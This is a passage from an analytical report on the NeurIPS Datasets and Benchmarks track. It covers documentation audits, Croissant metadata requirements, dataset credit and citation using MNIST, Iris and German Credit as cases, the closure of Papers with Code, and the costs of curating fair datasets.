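A more general objection is that a rule rewarding demonstrated uses gives no credit for later uses that a dataset's makers did not foresee. Infrastructure is valuable partly because of such uses, and the use of the Adult dataset in fairness research is an example. But the Adult dataset suits fairness research badly, for reasons that a clear statement of its limits might have revealed. Asking authors to state limits seems right in every case, while requiring a measured improvement is harder to defend for data that is rare or expensive to collect.

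The change is probably small for most of the track's authors, because most of them already presented their datasets as part of an evaluation. Datasets without an evaluation made up at most 16 percent of the papers accepted in 2025, and probably less. NeurIPS sent out its 2026 decisions on 24 September, and the conference runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to its newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors had to name a main type of contribution in 2026, so the chairs can now count how many new datasets were submitted and how many were accepted. To see whether the new rules made a difference, someone would have to sort the 2025 papers the same way.

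### Equal or second-rank

When the track began, its papers looked second-rank because NeurIPS published them in separate "associated proceedings". Vanschoren and Yeung had called the track an "incubator", which suggests something provisional. By 2025 the papers appeared in the main proceedings (NeurIPS, 2025), and the chairs aimed for an equally strict review. Authors apparently still want reassurance, since the first question in the 2026 FAQ is whether papers will appear in "exactly the same proceedings" as those of the main track, and the answer is yes.

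Prizes have changed in a similar way. The track had its own best-paper awards from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, one of the conference's four best papers came from the track, according to the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). The track received under a tenth of that year's submissions to the two tracks, so one prize in four is more than its share. But a single prize is weak evidence, and NeurIPS may have reserved it for the track. The winning paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, is about how similar language models' outputs are. Its title refers to a finding about models, which may have helped it with judges who would have found a plain dataset less exciting.

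The same fact sheet lists 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances for the 2025 conference, but these figures cover only the main track. Its total of 240 senior area chairs includes both the main track's 199 and the 41 from Datasets and Benchmarks. The conference seems to have counted the track's chairs but left out its papers, probably by mistake. Anyone who relies on the summary will miss nearly 2,000 submissions to the track.

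Outside researchers sometimes deliberately leave the track out of their studies. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) studied how openly AI researchers share their work, but counted only main-track papers from NeurIPS. This is defensible because the track requires authors to share data, so including it would have raised the conference's average. However, the study therefore omits some of the most openly shared work at NeurIPS.

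The strongest evidence for a separate track is the number of papers. For years the main track accepted fewer than five dataset papers a year, while the new track accepted well over a hundred in its first year. Specialised reviewing may also affect how authors prepare their data. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) compared dataset papers at several conferences from 2022 to 2024. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, consistently had the smallest share of papers with labelling guidelines and quality checks, and the paper urges it to adopt measures like those at NeurIPS. The comparison doesn't prove that the track caused the difference, because computer vision researchers may already have had other habits.

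A separate track also makes dataset authors dependent on it. Authors cannot switch tracks after submitting or send a paper to two tracks at once, and a paper that the chairs consider irrelevant to its track risks rejection without review. NeurIPS now directs papers whose main contribution is a dataset to Evaluations and Datasets. If the chairs of that track decide that a certain kind of dataset is out of scope, its makers have little reason to expect the main track to accept it. The 2026 wording therefore matters more than it would at a conference where dataset papers could be submitted to either track.

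The chairs of the main track wrote in NeurIPS's 2025 review that each track is different and should not use exactly the same processes. Reviewers' trouble scoring datasets supports that view and is a reason not to merge the tracks, even though they now share deadlines, proceedings and most procedures. In a merged track, reviewers who mostly work on algorithms would compare a dataset for a small field directly with algorithms that come with a measured improvement. NeurIPS published fewer than five dataset papers a year under a similar arrangement.

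The conference controls its proceedings and prizes, but not how much a paper counts on the job market. A hiring committee can see from a publication list that a paper came from the dataset track, and may give it less weight regardless of the acceptance rate. Researchers could test this by showing committees applications that differ only in whether the papers are from the main track or the dataset track, and comparing whom they would interview.

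## Whether published datasets became better documented

The NeurIPS track gave researchers a place to publish dataset papers, but the number of papers doesn't show whether authors made or described their datasets any better. Two research teams examined how well authors described their data in papers from the track's first three years, 2021 to 2023, and neither found steady improvement. NeurIPS has since required authors to describe their datasets in a standard format that a computer can check.

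### A marking scheme from libraries and archives

Data curation means looking after data over its whole life so that others can find, trust and reuse it. It grew out of libraries and archives, whose curators choose what to keep. Machine-learning papers more often present a dataset's size as an achievement. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) drew this contrast in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* and turned the principles of curation into a rubric for scoring dataset documentation. They tried the rubric on 25 datasets and revised it as they went, partly because the two fields use some of the same words with different meanings.

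The rubric has 18 elements in five categories.

| Category | Elements | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Context, purpose and motivation; requirements | Why the dataset exists, and a plan for creating it |
| Ethicality and reflexivity | Ethicality; domain knowledge and data practices; context awareness; environmental footprint | Consent, benefits weighed against harms, and the makers' influence on the data |
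| Data pipeline | Collection; processing; annotation | How the makers gathered, changed and labelled the data, and why they did it that way |
| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; structured documentation | Whether the data fits its purpose and others can verify it |
| Data management | Findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability | Whether other people and programs can find, obtain and use the data |

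Reviewers first decide whether the documentation passes or fails a minimum standard on each element. If it passes, they also score it "full", "partial" or "none" against a standard of excellence. For example, a paper could pass on reliability by describing the videos its screen captures came from, but it would fall short of excellence if nobody else could get the videos and check what the captures showed.

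The team reported its main results in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024). For the final round, they picked ten datasets at random from each of the three years, and two reviewers scored each one. All 30 met the criteria for purpose, suitability and reliability, and 93 percent of the scores for collection, processing and annotation were passes. Authors have to explain most of these elements to get a dataset paper published. Documentation of the other elements was uneven. Overall, the best dataset met 86 percent of the minimum standards and the worst met 39 percent.

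The two reviewers' scores for a dataset usually agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers could read each other's evaluations and revise their own, which probably raised this figure.

### Two criteria that every dataset failed

None of the 30 datasets passed the criteria for context awareness or environmental footprint. Context awareness required a positionality statement, in which researchers explain how their own background and views may have affected their choices. Naming their universities was not enough. Environmental footprint required a measurement of the environmental impact of creating the dataset.

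Both criteria make sense for some datasets. People who label posts as hateful apply their own idea of hatred, so users of the labels would want to know something about those people. Several datasets in the sample had billions of items, which may take a lot of energy to collect and process. But a positionality statement would add little to a simulation of flowing water, and storing a table of a few hundred rows takes almost no energy. Neither criterion is among the track's requirements that Bhardwaj and colleagues list, so authors had little reason to think of either. The zeros mainly show that the customs of machine learning are far from those of data curation.

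The two criteria are poor tests of individual datasets, because they can't separate a careful team from a careless one if everybody fails. They also lower all the scores. No dataset in the sample passed more than 16 of the 18 elements, or 89 percent, so the best one, at 86 percent, met nearly every standard that any of them met.

However, they can't explain a change over time, since they lowered the scores by the same amount every year. The median dataset passed 14 of the 18 elements (78 percent) in 2021, 12 (67 percent) in 2022 and 11 (61 percent) in 2023. The median share of "full" scores fell from 29 to 25 to 13 percent. Meanwhile, NeurIPS made its written rules stricter, adding requirements on long-term preservation and permanent identifiers.

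The sample has only ten datasets a year, so a few unusual ones could produce such a fall. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a slight downward trend in their text but "no change" in the chart's caption, and they conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement. That conclusion is justified, but a claim that documentation got worse would need a larger sample.

### Ethics, hosting and licences in 238 papers

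Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, read many more papers but asked fewer questions about each. They covered all 73 dataset papers from 2021, all 85 from 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. (The 73 is about half the number that Vanschoren and Yeung's rough percentages imply for 2021.)

In 57 percent of the papers, authors had taken at least some of their data from an outside source, such as a website or a hospital. They often wrote only that they had "collected" or "exported" it. A reader couldn't tell whether they had downloaded a finished file or scraped web pages and cleaned up the result, and scraping and cleaning leave far more room for mistakes. Authors who gathered their own data generally described their equipment and methods in detail. But of the 41 papers that used crowd workers for labelling, 13 didn't name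 the recruitment platform, so readers couldn't look into the working conditions.

Wu and colleagues counted any reasoning about ethics, potential harms or broader impacts as an ethical disclosure, but found one in only 96 papers, or 40 percent. Most of these disclosures were about privacy, unrepresentative samples or misuse. On privacy, authors usually described removing names or faces from the data, and seldom discussed what else they might owe the people in it.

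The datasets were scattered across the web. Personal or laboratory websites hosted the data for 44 papers, the research repository Zenodo for 34, the code-sharing site GitHub for 33 and Google Drive for 32. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosted the data for only 20. Personal websites and cloud drives usually have no place for structured descriptions or version history, so a later user may not know whether a file has changed since the paper appeared. Wu and colleagues found no address in several papers and had to look for the datasets with a search engine.

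They also found no explicit licence for 36 of the papers (their table lists 30). Without a licence, a user can't easily tell whether it is legal to copy the data or train a commercial model on it. Even when authors had chosen a licence, they might have put it in the paper, in an appendix or on the hosting site.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from the track with papers in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets. About 65 percent of the track's papers discussed the limits on generalising from the data, against 8 percent in the journals, and 58 percent discussed social concerns, against 12 percent. Part of the gap may come from subject matter, because a dataset of ocean temperatures raises fewer social concerns than one of faces. Still, the comparison suggests that the track's authors wrote more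 about these matters than many other dataset authors, even if they did not improve from year to year.

### Why the two audits disagree about datasheets

Both teams looked for structured documentation. The best-known kind is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues devised. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer a fixed list of questions, from why they created the dataset to who will maintain it.

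Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the share of datasets with structured documentation fell from 80 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2023. Wu and colleagues found datasheets in 48 percent of papers in 2021, 62 percent in 2022 and 53 percent in 2023. The two studies disagree mainly about 2021.

The completed checklist in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark paper, shows that NeurIPS recommended using a datasheet, a "nutrition label", a data statement for language datasets or an accountability framework. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave credit for alternatives such as data statements, while Wu and colleagues counted only datasheets. Wu and colleagues also read only what authors had submitted, so they would have missed a datasheet on a dataset's own website. They say their percentages may be a lower bound.

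The samples were also small, so the fall from 80 to 50 percent was a fall from eight datasets to five. If 65 percent of all datasets had structured documentation in both years, two random samples of ten would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap between the studies in 2021, because if the true share that year was 48 percent, a random sample of ten would include eight or more datasets with structured documentation only about 4 percent of the time. The broader definition probably accounts for some of that gap.

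Although datasheets were recommended, they had not become standard. The larger study, which is the better guide to the trend, found them in roughly half of the papers throughout. Its 2023 figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the share may hardly have changed from either earlier year.

### Required hosting and Croissant files

In 2025, NeurIPS moved from recommendations to requirements. Authors had to host datasets in lasting public repositories and supply a Croissant file, and the conference warned that it might reject a paper without review if the file was invalid or reviewers could not access the data.

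Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Each record is a text file that lists a dataset's properties under standard names. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) give an example for a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. They made it with their own tool, which generates Croissant files on the user's computer.

| Part of the record | Entries in the example | Use |
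|---|---|---|
| General description | Name, version 2.2, publication date, six creators, licence, web address | People and search engines can find and cite the dataset |
| Files | "admissions.csv.gz", its location and a checksum | A program can fetch the file and notice any change to it |
| Records and fields | A table of admissions, with a whole number for each patient and a date and time of admission | A program can load the table correctly |
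| Responsible AI fields | Intended for clinical research and model development; "not for clinical decisions"; identifying details removed | Users can judge whether the data suits their purpose |

The checksum is a string of 64 characters calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anybody alters the file. Two researchers can therefore confirm that they tested their models on exactly the same data, which Google Drive did not let them do. When Al Attrach and colleagues removed one file, renamed another and renamed a column, the Croissant software detected all three changes.

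Hugging Face, Kaggle and other large platforms automatically generate the core of a dataset's record from uploaded files. Writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, and some hospitals and companies cannot use the platforms because they are not allowed to upload their data.

The rules changed where authors put their datasets. The track accepted 497 papers in 2025, about a quarter of submissions. Al Attrach and colleagues found that 321 of them used Hugging Face, compared with 20 of the 238 earlier papers. They retrieved a Croissant record for 426 of the 497, or 86 percent. Nearly all of the others gave no public dataset address, often because the paper was about a method or a testing procedure. A record existed for 423 of the 425 papers that gave an address.

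That is almost full compliance, but most of the records came from platforms that produce one for any suitable upload. A record of this kind shows that somebody uploaded a file in the right format. It may not even describe the file correctly. In one set of intensive-care records, four columns gave times in minutes since a patient's admission, and Kaggle's software labelled them as dates. A program could read that record without complaint and still misinterpret the data. (Al Attrach and colleagues reported the mistake while comparing Kaggle with their own tool, so they had a reason to look for faults.)

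Authors did worse on the entries that platforms couldn't fill in for them. In *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*, NeurIPS reported that 11.9 percent of records lacked a licence when authors first submitted them, and 4.9 percent lacked a description of the dataset. Wu and colleagues could not find a licence for about 15 percent of published papers. Authors could still correct the 2025 records after first submitting them, so the published papers may have improved by more than these numbers suggest.

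### From optional to compulsory Responsible AI fields

Croissant's Responsible AI fields cover the same topics as a datasheet, such as how people collected the data and what biases it has. NeurIPS left the fields optional in 2025, and few authors filled them in. The chairs of its Evaluations and Datasets Track then made them compulsory for 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, said this would help researchers understand when and how to use a dataset, and offered an online editor for filling in the fields.

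The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list eight compulsory fields. Authors must state:

- the dataset's limitations, including uses they advise against;
- its known or suspected biases;
- any personal or sensitive information in it;
- its intended uses, with evidence that the data measures what they say it measures;
- its possible social effects, good and bad;
- whether any of the data is synthetic, meaning that a program generated it;
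- the datasets from which they derived it;
- how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled it.

The hospital record above would fail these rules because it has only three of the eight required entries. Its one-line statement of limitations also omits which patients are missing from the data and what doctors chose to record. Al Attrach and colleagues say that datasheets remain necessary because Croissant doesn't describe collection methods. That is true of the core fields, but the 2026 requirements include the collection period, the places covered and the instructions given to labellers, so an author who met them fully would have written much of a datasheet.

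It is too early to say how many authors submitted a valid Croissant file to NeurIPS in 2026. According to that year's reviewing guidelines, the conference checked submissions after the full-paper deadline and rejected those that clearly lacked one, though the check may have missed some failures. The guidelines give no figures. NeurIPS published its 2025 report after that year's decisions, so figures for 2026 may follow.

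Better evidence exists about what authors write when nobody requires a form. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) examined 602 papers about datasets, mostly popular ones from Hugging Face, for the information needed to fill in 30 Croissant fields. The average paper contained enough for 19. More than 90 percent discussed intended uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected, what was missing from it or how the makers had filled the gaps. People checked only 102 of the papers, so the figures for the other 500 depend on how accurately a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read them.

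Authors may therefore find the compulsory questions about uses and limitations easy, since they already write about them. They neglect plainer and often more useful information, such as when the data was collected. A model that predicts house prices from undated data could be learning from prices of any decade. NeurIPS asks for the collection period, but only as one detail within the long final field, so an author can easily leave it out.

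Authors can also have a language model draft the answers. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems and found them far from reliable on the long Responsible AI fields, which require combining facts from different parts of a paper. Models sometimes invented an answer where the paper had none. Plausible answers are now much easier to produce, but checking them still takes a person's time because NeurIPS forbids the track's reviewers to use language models at all.

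### A completed form and a well-made dataset

The NeurIPS validator, which authors run before submitting, tests whether a Croissant file follows the format, whether the required Responsible AI fields are present, and whether a program can load records from the dataset in a reasonable time. These tests catch broken links and missing answers but not false answers, and reviewers have to notice empty phrases or placeholder text themselves.

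A validator can confirm that a dataset's licence field contains a licence, but a lawyer would have to work out whether the dataset's makers had the right to grant it. MineDojo, one of the datasets that Wu and colleagues reviewed, draws on material about the game Minecraft from YouTube, Reddit and a fan encyclopedia, each with its own terms. Its makers applied new licences to the combined collections.

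Accurate answers don't make a dataset good. TIMIT, for example, was thoroughly documented but had few Black speakers. A team could also label its data carefully but describe it poorly. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* makes a related complaint that the track's rules up to 2025 mainly emphasised description.

Documentation is still useful because a frank account of a dataset's limits lets users reject an unsuitable dataset without first training a model on it. But someone has to check the description against the data, and at NeurIPS that is the reviewers' job.

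NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers after the 2025 decisions. Of the 851 authors who answered, 82 percent said hosting had gone smoothly, while 16 percent had difficulties, for example with datasets larger than a terabyte. Fifty-eight percent agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 63 percent said the hosting and metadata rules were effective in raising quality standards. These answers show that most authors accepted the extra work, but their opinions are weak evidence of whether the datasets improved.

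The 155 reviewers who answered were also mostly positive. 77 percent found the datasets easy to open, and 69 percent found the automated reports on each dataset's metadata useful. But 11 percent, or about 17 people, judged the submission from the paper alone, without inspecting the data directly. Some of them may have tried to open the data and failed, since about a tenth of the reviewers reported problems such as broken links.

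The true share of reviewers who skipped the data may well be higher than 11 percent, because only about 6 percent of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered the survey, and those who skipped the data were probably less likely to respond. The other 89 percent did not necessarily check the data thoroughly, since a reviewer could honestly claim to have inspected a file after opening it and scrolling through ten rows.

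### The cost of checking

Bhardwaj and colleagues want NeurIPS to appoint separate documentation reviewers, whose findings would count towards the decision on a paper. At first these reviewers might see only flagged papers, as the conference's ethics reviewers do. As a rough guide to the time needed, scoring a dataset in the rubric audit took between 35 minutes and two hours, and about an hour on average in the later rounds.

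If two people had checked each of the 1,995 submissions in 2025, at an hour per check, the work would have taken about 4,000 hours. That is two years of full-time work for one person, or an hour and a half for each of the track's 2,680 reviewers. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues reached an hour per dataset only after several rounds of practice. If every check took as long as their slowest, the total would be nearly 8,000 hours.

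NeurIPS could save most of this time by checking only the papers it was about to accept. Checking each of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 twice would have taken about 1,000 hours, or less because some had no dataset. The chairs would need to give authors time to correct their documentation and decide what to do with a paper that had good reviews but a misleading description.

All these estimates cover reading the documentation, and checking labels would take additional time. A checker who draws 300 examples at random and spends ten seconds on each would finish in 50 minutes. If all 300 labels are right, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is very probably below 1 percent. This check would be worthwhile for pictures of animals, but ten seconds is not enough for a chest X-ray, and few reviewers are radiologists.

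The checker would also have to draw the examples from the full dataset. For datasets larger than 4 gigabytes, NeurIPS has authors provide a smaller sample and explain how they made it. This spares reviewers a long download, but authors could unintentionally leave the worst examples out of the sample.

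## Who gets credit for a dataset, from MNIST onward

A Croissant file can list a dataset's creators, but other researchers still decide whom to cite. For MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, they mostly cited people who had not collected the handwriting. In the early 1990s, Wilson, Garris and Wilkinson at the standards institute NIST gave people forms to fill in by hand and digitised the results. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023), in *DMLR*, counted fewer than 150 citations for their publications combined, as of 4 October 2023. The paper that researchers usually cite for MNIST had about 60,000. It introduced LeNet, a neural network for reading documents, and did not cite the NIST researchers.

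The gap exists partly because many people cite the LeNet paper for its network, and nobody knows how many of the 60,000 citations were for the digits. The lower figure may also be an undercount, because other researchers credit the same collection to a 1995 NIST report by Grother and Hanaoka. Oala and colleagues were promoting a new journal for data research, so a striking example suited them, but they also name two datasets whose creators did become famous, ImageNet and CIFAR.

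### How MNIST lost its history

NIST had released its digits in two parts. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training set, and 500 high-school students wrote the test set, which was considerably harder. LeCun, Cortes and Burges wanted training and test data of the same kind, so in 1994 they mixed the two groups. They shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a larger square, producing 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images. They then cut the test set to 10,000, possibly because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 images disappeared.

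The published description of how MNIST was made was two paragraphs long. When Yadav and Bottou (2019) tried to follow it in *Cold Case*, their version had one zero too many and one eight too few. The description miscounted the students' digits and left out how the creators had cropped the images and rounded the positions of their centres. Later papers repeated it with the wrong names for the NIST sets.

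Yadav and Bottou rebuilt MNIST by working backwards from its images. They started with old code that resized pictures in an unusual way and compared its output with the originals. The lightest zero was the same digit in both versions, so they adjusted the code until the grey pixels along its edges agreed. A program then paired every rebuilt training image with its closest original, and they used the worst matches to find the remaining mistakes. An extra zero in their version, for example, was a duplicate that MNIST's creators had quietly removed. In the end, 59,853 of the 60,000 training images lined up with the originals and 147 were off by one pixel.

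Yadav and Bottou could now trace each digit to its writer, because NIST had kept that information. Almost half of the standard test set had been written by just 48 Census Bureau employees. They also recovered the 50,000 missing test images, which no one had used to choose between models. A version of LeNet got 0.82 percent of the standard test images wrong and 1.08 percent of the recovered ones. Other models also tended to do slightly worse on the recovered images, but their ranking hardly changed, as with the image benchmarks that Recht and his colleagues rebuilt.

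Yadav and Bottou attribute this to testing models on the same images. Suppose one model misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. Each error rate has a margin of about 0.3 percentage points, so 2.0 and 1.7 percent seem too close to distinguish. But if the first model alone misreads 40 digits and the second alone misreads 10, the difference is 30, and a digit-by-digit comparison needs a difference of only 1.7 × √(40 + 10), or about 12, to tell them apart. A ranking can therefore remain reliable through much more reuse of a test set than the scores themselves.

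The story complicates the vicious circle that Hutchinson and colleagues described, in which a lack of credit leads to poor documentation. The NIST staff kept good records despite receiving little credit. MNIST's creators became famous but lost their records, though the fame came too late to have had much influence on what they wrote down in 1994. As with the speech dataset TIMIT, NIST's records seem to have been good because keeping them was part of its job. The reconstruction also needed luck, since it relied on Bottou having joined the MNIST benchmarking work in the summer of 1994 and on the three creators still being around to answer questions.

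### Where citations go wrong

A research paper has a fixed title and usually a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, that still leads to the paper if its web address changes, but many datasets have only a name. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Iris, a table of flower measurements that students and researchers have used for decades and that has circulated in several versions. In one version, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 centimetres instead of 4, and another has errors in the 35th and 38th flowers. Two papers that report accuracy "on Iris" may therefore have used different data, and citing the dataset by name doesn't show which version each paper used.

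German Credit, a table of bank customers, had a worse fault. Its documentation in the University of California, Irvine, repository mixed up the codes for eight variables, so anyone who trusted it would mistake tenants for homeowners. Groemping tracked down early papers about the data, worked out the right codes and donated a corrected dataset, named South German Credit, in 2019. Researchers have still used the 1994 original widely.

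Even a citation to the right paper may not mean that the data was used. One dataset creator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* could not tell whether people who cited the paper had used the data or only liked the idea. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's circuitry, notes that when a dataset is a by-product of a paper about something else, other researchers may cite the paper without having any interest in the data. Citation counts can be too high for one dataset and too low for another, and there is no standard correction.

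A derived dataset also depends on the work of the people who made the original. MNIST is derived from NIST's handwriting samples, but someone who trains a model on it will probably cite neither NIST nor the people who filled in the forms.

### Identifiers, links and licences

Longjohn and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, draw on their experience as repository curators. They think repositories can fix much of this.

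| Remedy | What the repository does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset citations | Gives each dataset a DOI and a reference that users can copy | Authors may still cite only a model paper |
| Links between records | Connects the dataset to its creators, its introductory paper, related datasets and a contact person | The contact person may move on or stop answering |
| Licences | Helps creators choose a licence and displays it with the data | Many common licences were not written with model training in mind |

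Kaggle and Hugging Face already issue DOIs, and another repository, OpenML, counts how often people download a dataset and run experiments on it. Licences are less well documented. In a survey of more than 1,800 text datasets that Longjohn and colleagues cite, 69 percent had no licence specified on Hugging Face.

A DOI would have done little to get Wilson, Garris and Wilkinson credit, since the LeNet paper cited none of their publications. A link from MNIST's record to the NIST collection would have helped more, because an index could then count every use of MNIST as an indirect use of NIST's data, even when a paper didn't cite NIST. NeurIPS now requires dataset authors to name their sources, so such a count is becoming possible for new datasets.

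Longjohn and colleagues also expect that creators who receive more credit will take more care. They cite other researchers who share this view but do not test it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, gives some reason for doubt. It found that papers whose code ran without changes received more citations than papers with no accessible code, but it found no significant link between citations and measures of code quality. If the same is true of datasets, citations will encourage creators to make data easy to load, which is useful, but will do less to improve label accuracy.

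### A journal for data research

Oala and colleagues published their account of MNIST in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR). The journal opened for submissions in October 2023 and belongs to the same family as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the field's most respected journals. Reviewers know the authors' names, as they did for the NeurIPS track when it began. The editors-in-chief include Joaquin Vanschoren, who co-founded the NeurIPS track, and Neil Lawrence.

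The founders of DMLR wanted a second top venue because the NeurIPS track accepted 36 percent of submissions in 2022 and ran only once a year. A journal also has room for long papers and lets authors revise them in discussion with reviewers. DMLR's scope explicitly includes audits of existing datasets, and one of its first papers examined ImageNet.

DMLR is still small. Its second volume has five papers from 2024 and 13 from 2025. The third, for 2026, has at least 30, according to the journal, though at least four of those are chapters of what appears to be a book about AI competitions. The NeurIPS track accepted 497 papers in 2025. So the journal gives long or slow projects a place to publish, but most dataset papers still appear elsewhere.

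Language researchers have had their own venue for much longer. LREC, a conference on language resources, began in 1998. They also make more of their own datasets than other machine-learning researchers do, and reuse other people's less. LREC may have encouraged this, but text is also cheaper to collect and label than most other data.

### Twelve institutions and half of all use

That comparison comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of how researchers reuse datasets. The researchers took their data from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to the code and datasets they used. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets, and the researchers collected 60,647 papers associated with them. They then asked how unevenly papers in each area, such as face recognition, were spread across the available datasets.

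They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If paper counts for n datasets are x₁ to xₙ, with an average of x̄, then

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where the sum runs over every pair of datasets in both orders. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose an area has four datasets, and seven papers use the first while one paper uses each of the others. The differences add up to 36, and 36/80 is 0.45, which the correction raises to 0.60. The median area in 2020 had exactly this value. After allowing for the size and age of each area, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015.

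Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though many had been made for their own. In the median area, 62.5 percent of the datasets in use had been created for that task, yet about 58 percent of dataset use involved data borrowed from another task. Only 7.5 percent of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for it. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch suggested that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose the famous one because reviewers will recognise it.

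Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses, where one use means one paper using one dataset. Koch told AIhub that there were about 400 institutions in total, so the twelve made up about 3 percent of them. Most of the twelve owed their position to one or two very popular datasets.

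The method has weaknesses. Counting only the last author credits a joint project to a single institution, which may not be the one that collected the data. Papers with Code identified many uses by searching for a dataset's name, though Koch and colleagues discarded matches where the paper and dataset shared no task. They also left out datasets that nobody had reused, which makes the field look more equal than it is.

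*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used the same website and found a similar pattern. The most popular 10 percent of language datasets had as many papers as all the rest, as did the top 5 percent in computer vision. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the figures were 22 percent for language and 21 percent for vision. Some of the inequality therefore comes from age, since older datasets have had longer to gain users.

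### The loss of Papers with Code

Nobody can now extend these studies from the same source, because Papers with Code has closed. It began in 2018 as a community project and joined Facebook the following year, with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Coursera, an online education company, dates the closure to 24 July 2025. The site's old address leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face.

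*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the loss of Papers with Code as not fully recoverable, particularly for links that volunteers had added. That may overstate the loss of older records, because Coursera reports that anyone can still download the site's records of papers, datasets and results. But those files stopped growing in 2025. Hugging Face, the official successor, ranks models made public on its own site, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere.

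An engineer at Hugging Face launched a revival of PapersWithCode at a new address in May 2026. A week later, Niels (2026) reported about 3,000 results in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* and said that AI filled in details such as a paper's task and code. The new site may grow into a full replacement, but it again depends on the staff of one company.

The closure matters for credit because a dataset's creator could point to the site as evidence of use. The site also carried warnings, such as one against using Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn because of offensive content. A permanent identifier is supposed to outlast a website, but somebody still has to maintain the page it leads to.

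### Whether citations would reward the already famous

If hiring committees counted uses of datasets as they count citations of papers, about half of the new credit would go to the twelve institutions that Koch and colleagues identified. They concluded that rewarding dataset work might not be enough to broaden the range of datasets people use. They describe a "Matthew effect", in which a popular benchmark attracts users because it is popular, and its makers gain standing that helps their next one. Emily Denton co-wrote both this study and the earlier proposal by Hutchinson and colleagues, so the qualification comes from someone who supports the general idea.

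Proper citation could do more for individuals than for famous laboratories, which gain little from another thousand citations. A doctoral student could show an employer that their speech dataset has 30 documented users. Proper citation would also move some credit from people who repackage data to people who collected it. Both benefits depend on how committees interpret the counts. Ranking datasets by total use would favour the famous laboratories, while asking whether a dataset had become important within its own small field would give the student a chance.

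Koch and colleagues want more money for dataset projects at poorer institutions. Good datasets can cost millions of dollars, Koch told AIhub, and credit cannot cover that expense because researchers receive it only after somebody has paid for the work. Funding alone would not guarantee users. Researchers in most areas already create datasets that few people adopt, and for new ones to catch on, reviewers would have to accept results on unfamiliar data.

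### What a careful dataset costs its makers

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* describes the time and money that making a dataset can take. Between November 2023 and March 2024, its researchers interviewed 30 people in universities and companies who had made a dataset with fairness in mind, for example by including people from many countries or paying labellers properly. One spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. Another offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images, and still had trouble recruiting them.

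Careful work can also make a paper harder to publish. Some participants wanted labellers from different backgrounds to disagree about subjective questions, such as what counts as offensive, but reviewers may treat disagreement as a sign of poor quality. Another participant had built an image dataset from many regions but could not demonstrate its value because no fair dataset existed to test it against. The 2026 NeurIPS rules, which call for a measured improvement from training data, would make that participant's position more difficult.

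Datasets still cost money after publication. Those that store web links lose items as pages disappear, and the balance between groups will shift unless the replacements resemble the lost items. One participant said that no university or company wanted to spend millions every year on upkeep. A researcher on a short contract would help their career more by publishing the dataset and starting something new than by maintaining it.

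The study's participants did not have typical costs, because they had chosen an unusually demanding kind of dataset and most came from North America or Europe. They had also all finished at least one dataset, so the study could not include anyone who ran out of money before finishing one.

### Annotators and maintainers

Citations credit a paper's authors, and most people who work on a dataset are not authors. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced computer vision datasets. Of these papers, 36.6 percent gave no description of the people who labelled the images, and only 7.8 percent reported characteristics such as the labellers' age or sex.

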